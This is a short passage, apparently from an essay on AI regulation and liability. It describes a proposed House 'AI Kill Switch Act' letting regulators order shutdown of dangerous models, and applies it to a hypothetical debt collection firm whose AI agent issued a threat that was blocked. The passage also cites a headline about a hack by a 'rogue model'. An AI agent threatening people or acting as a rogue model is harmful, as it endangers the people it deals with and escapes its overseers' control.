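Regulators can act without a victim. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or limit dangerous models and to report incidents. Penalties could reach $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The bill targets leading developers, so it fits poorly with the debt collection firm in Case 3, but a consumer regulator with similar powers could order that firm to fix its agent after the first blocked threat. If a manager then ignored the order and kept the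 agent running, prosecutors could charge the manager and try to prove that the choice was deliberate.
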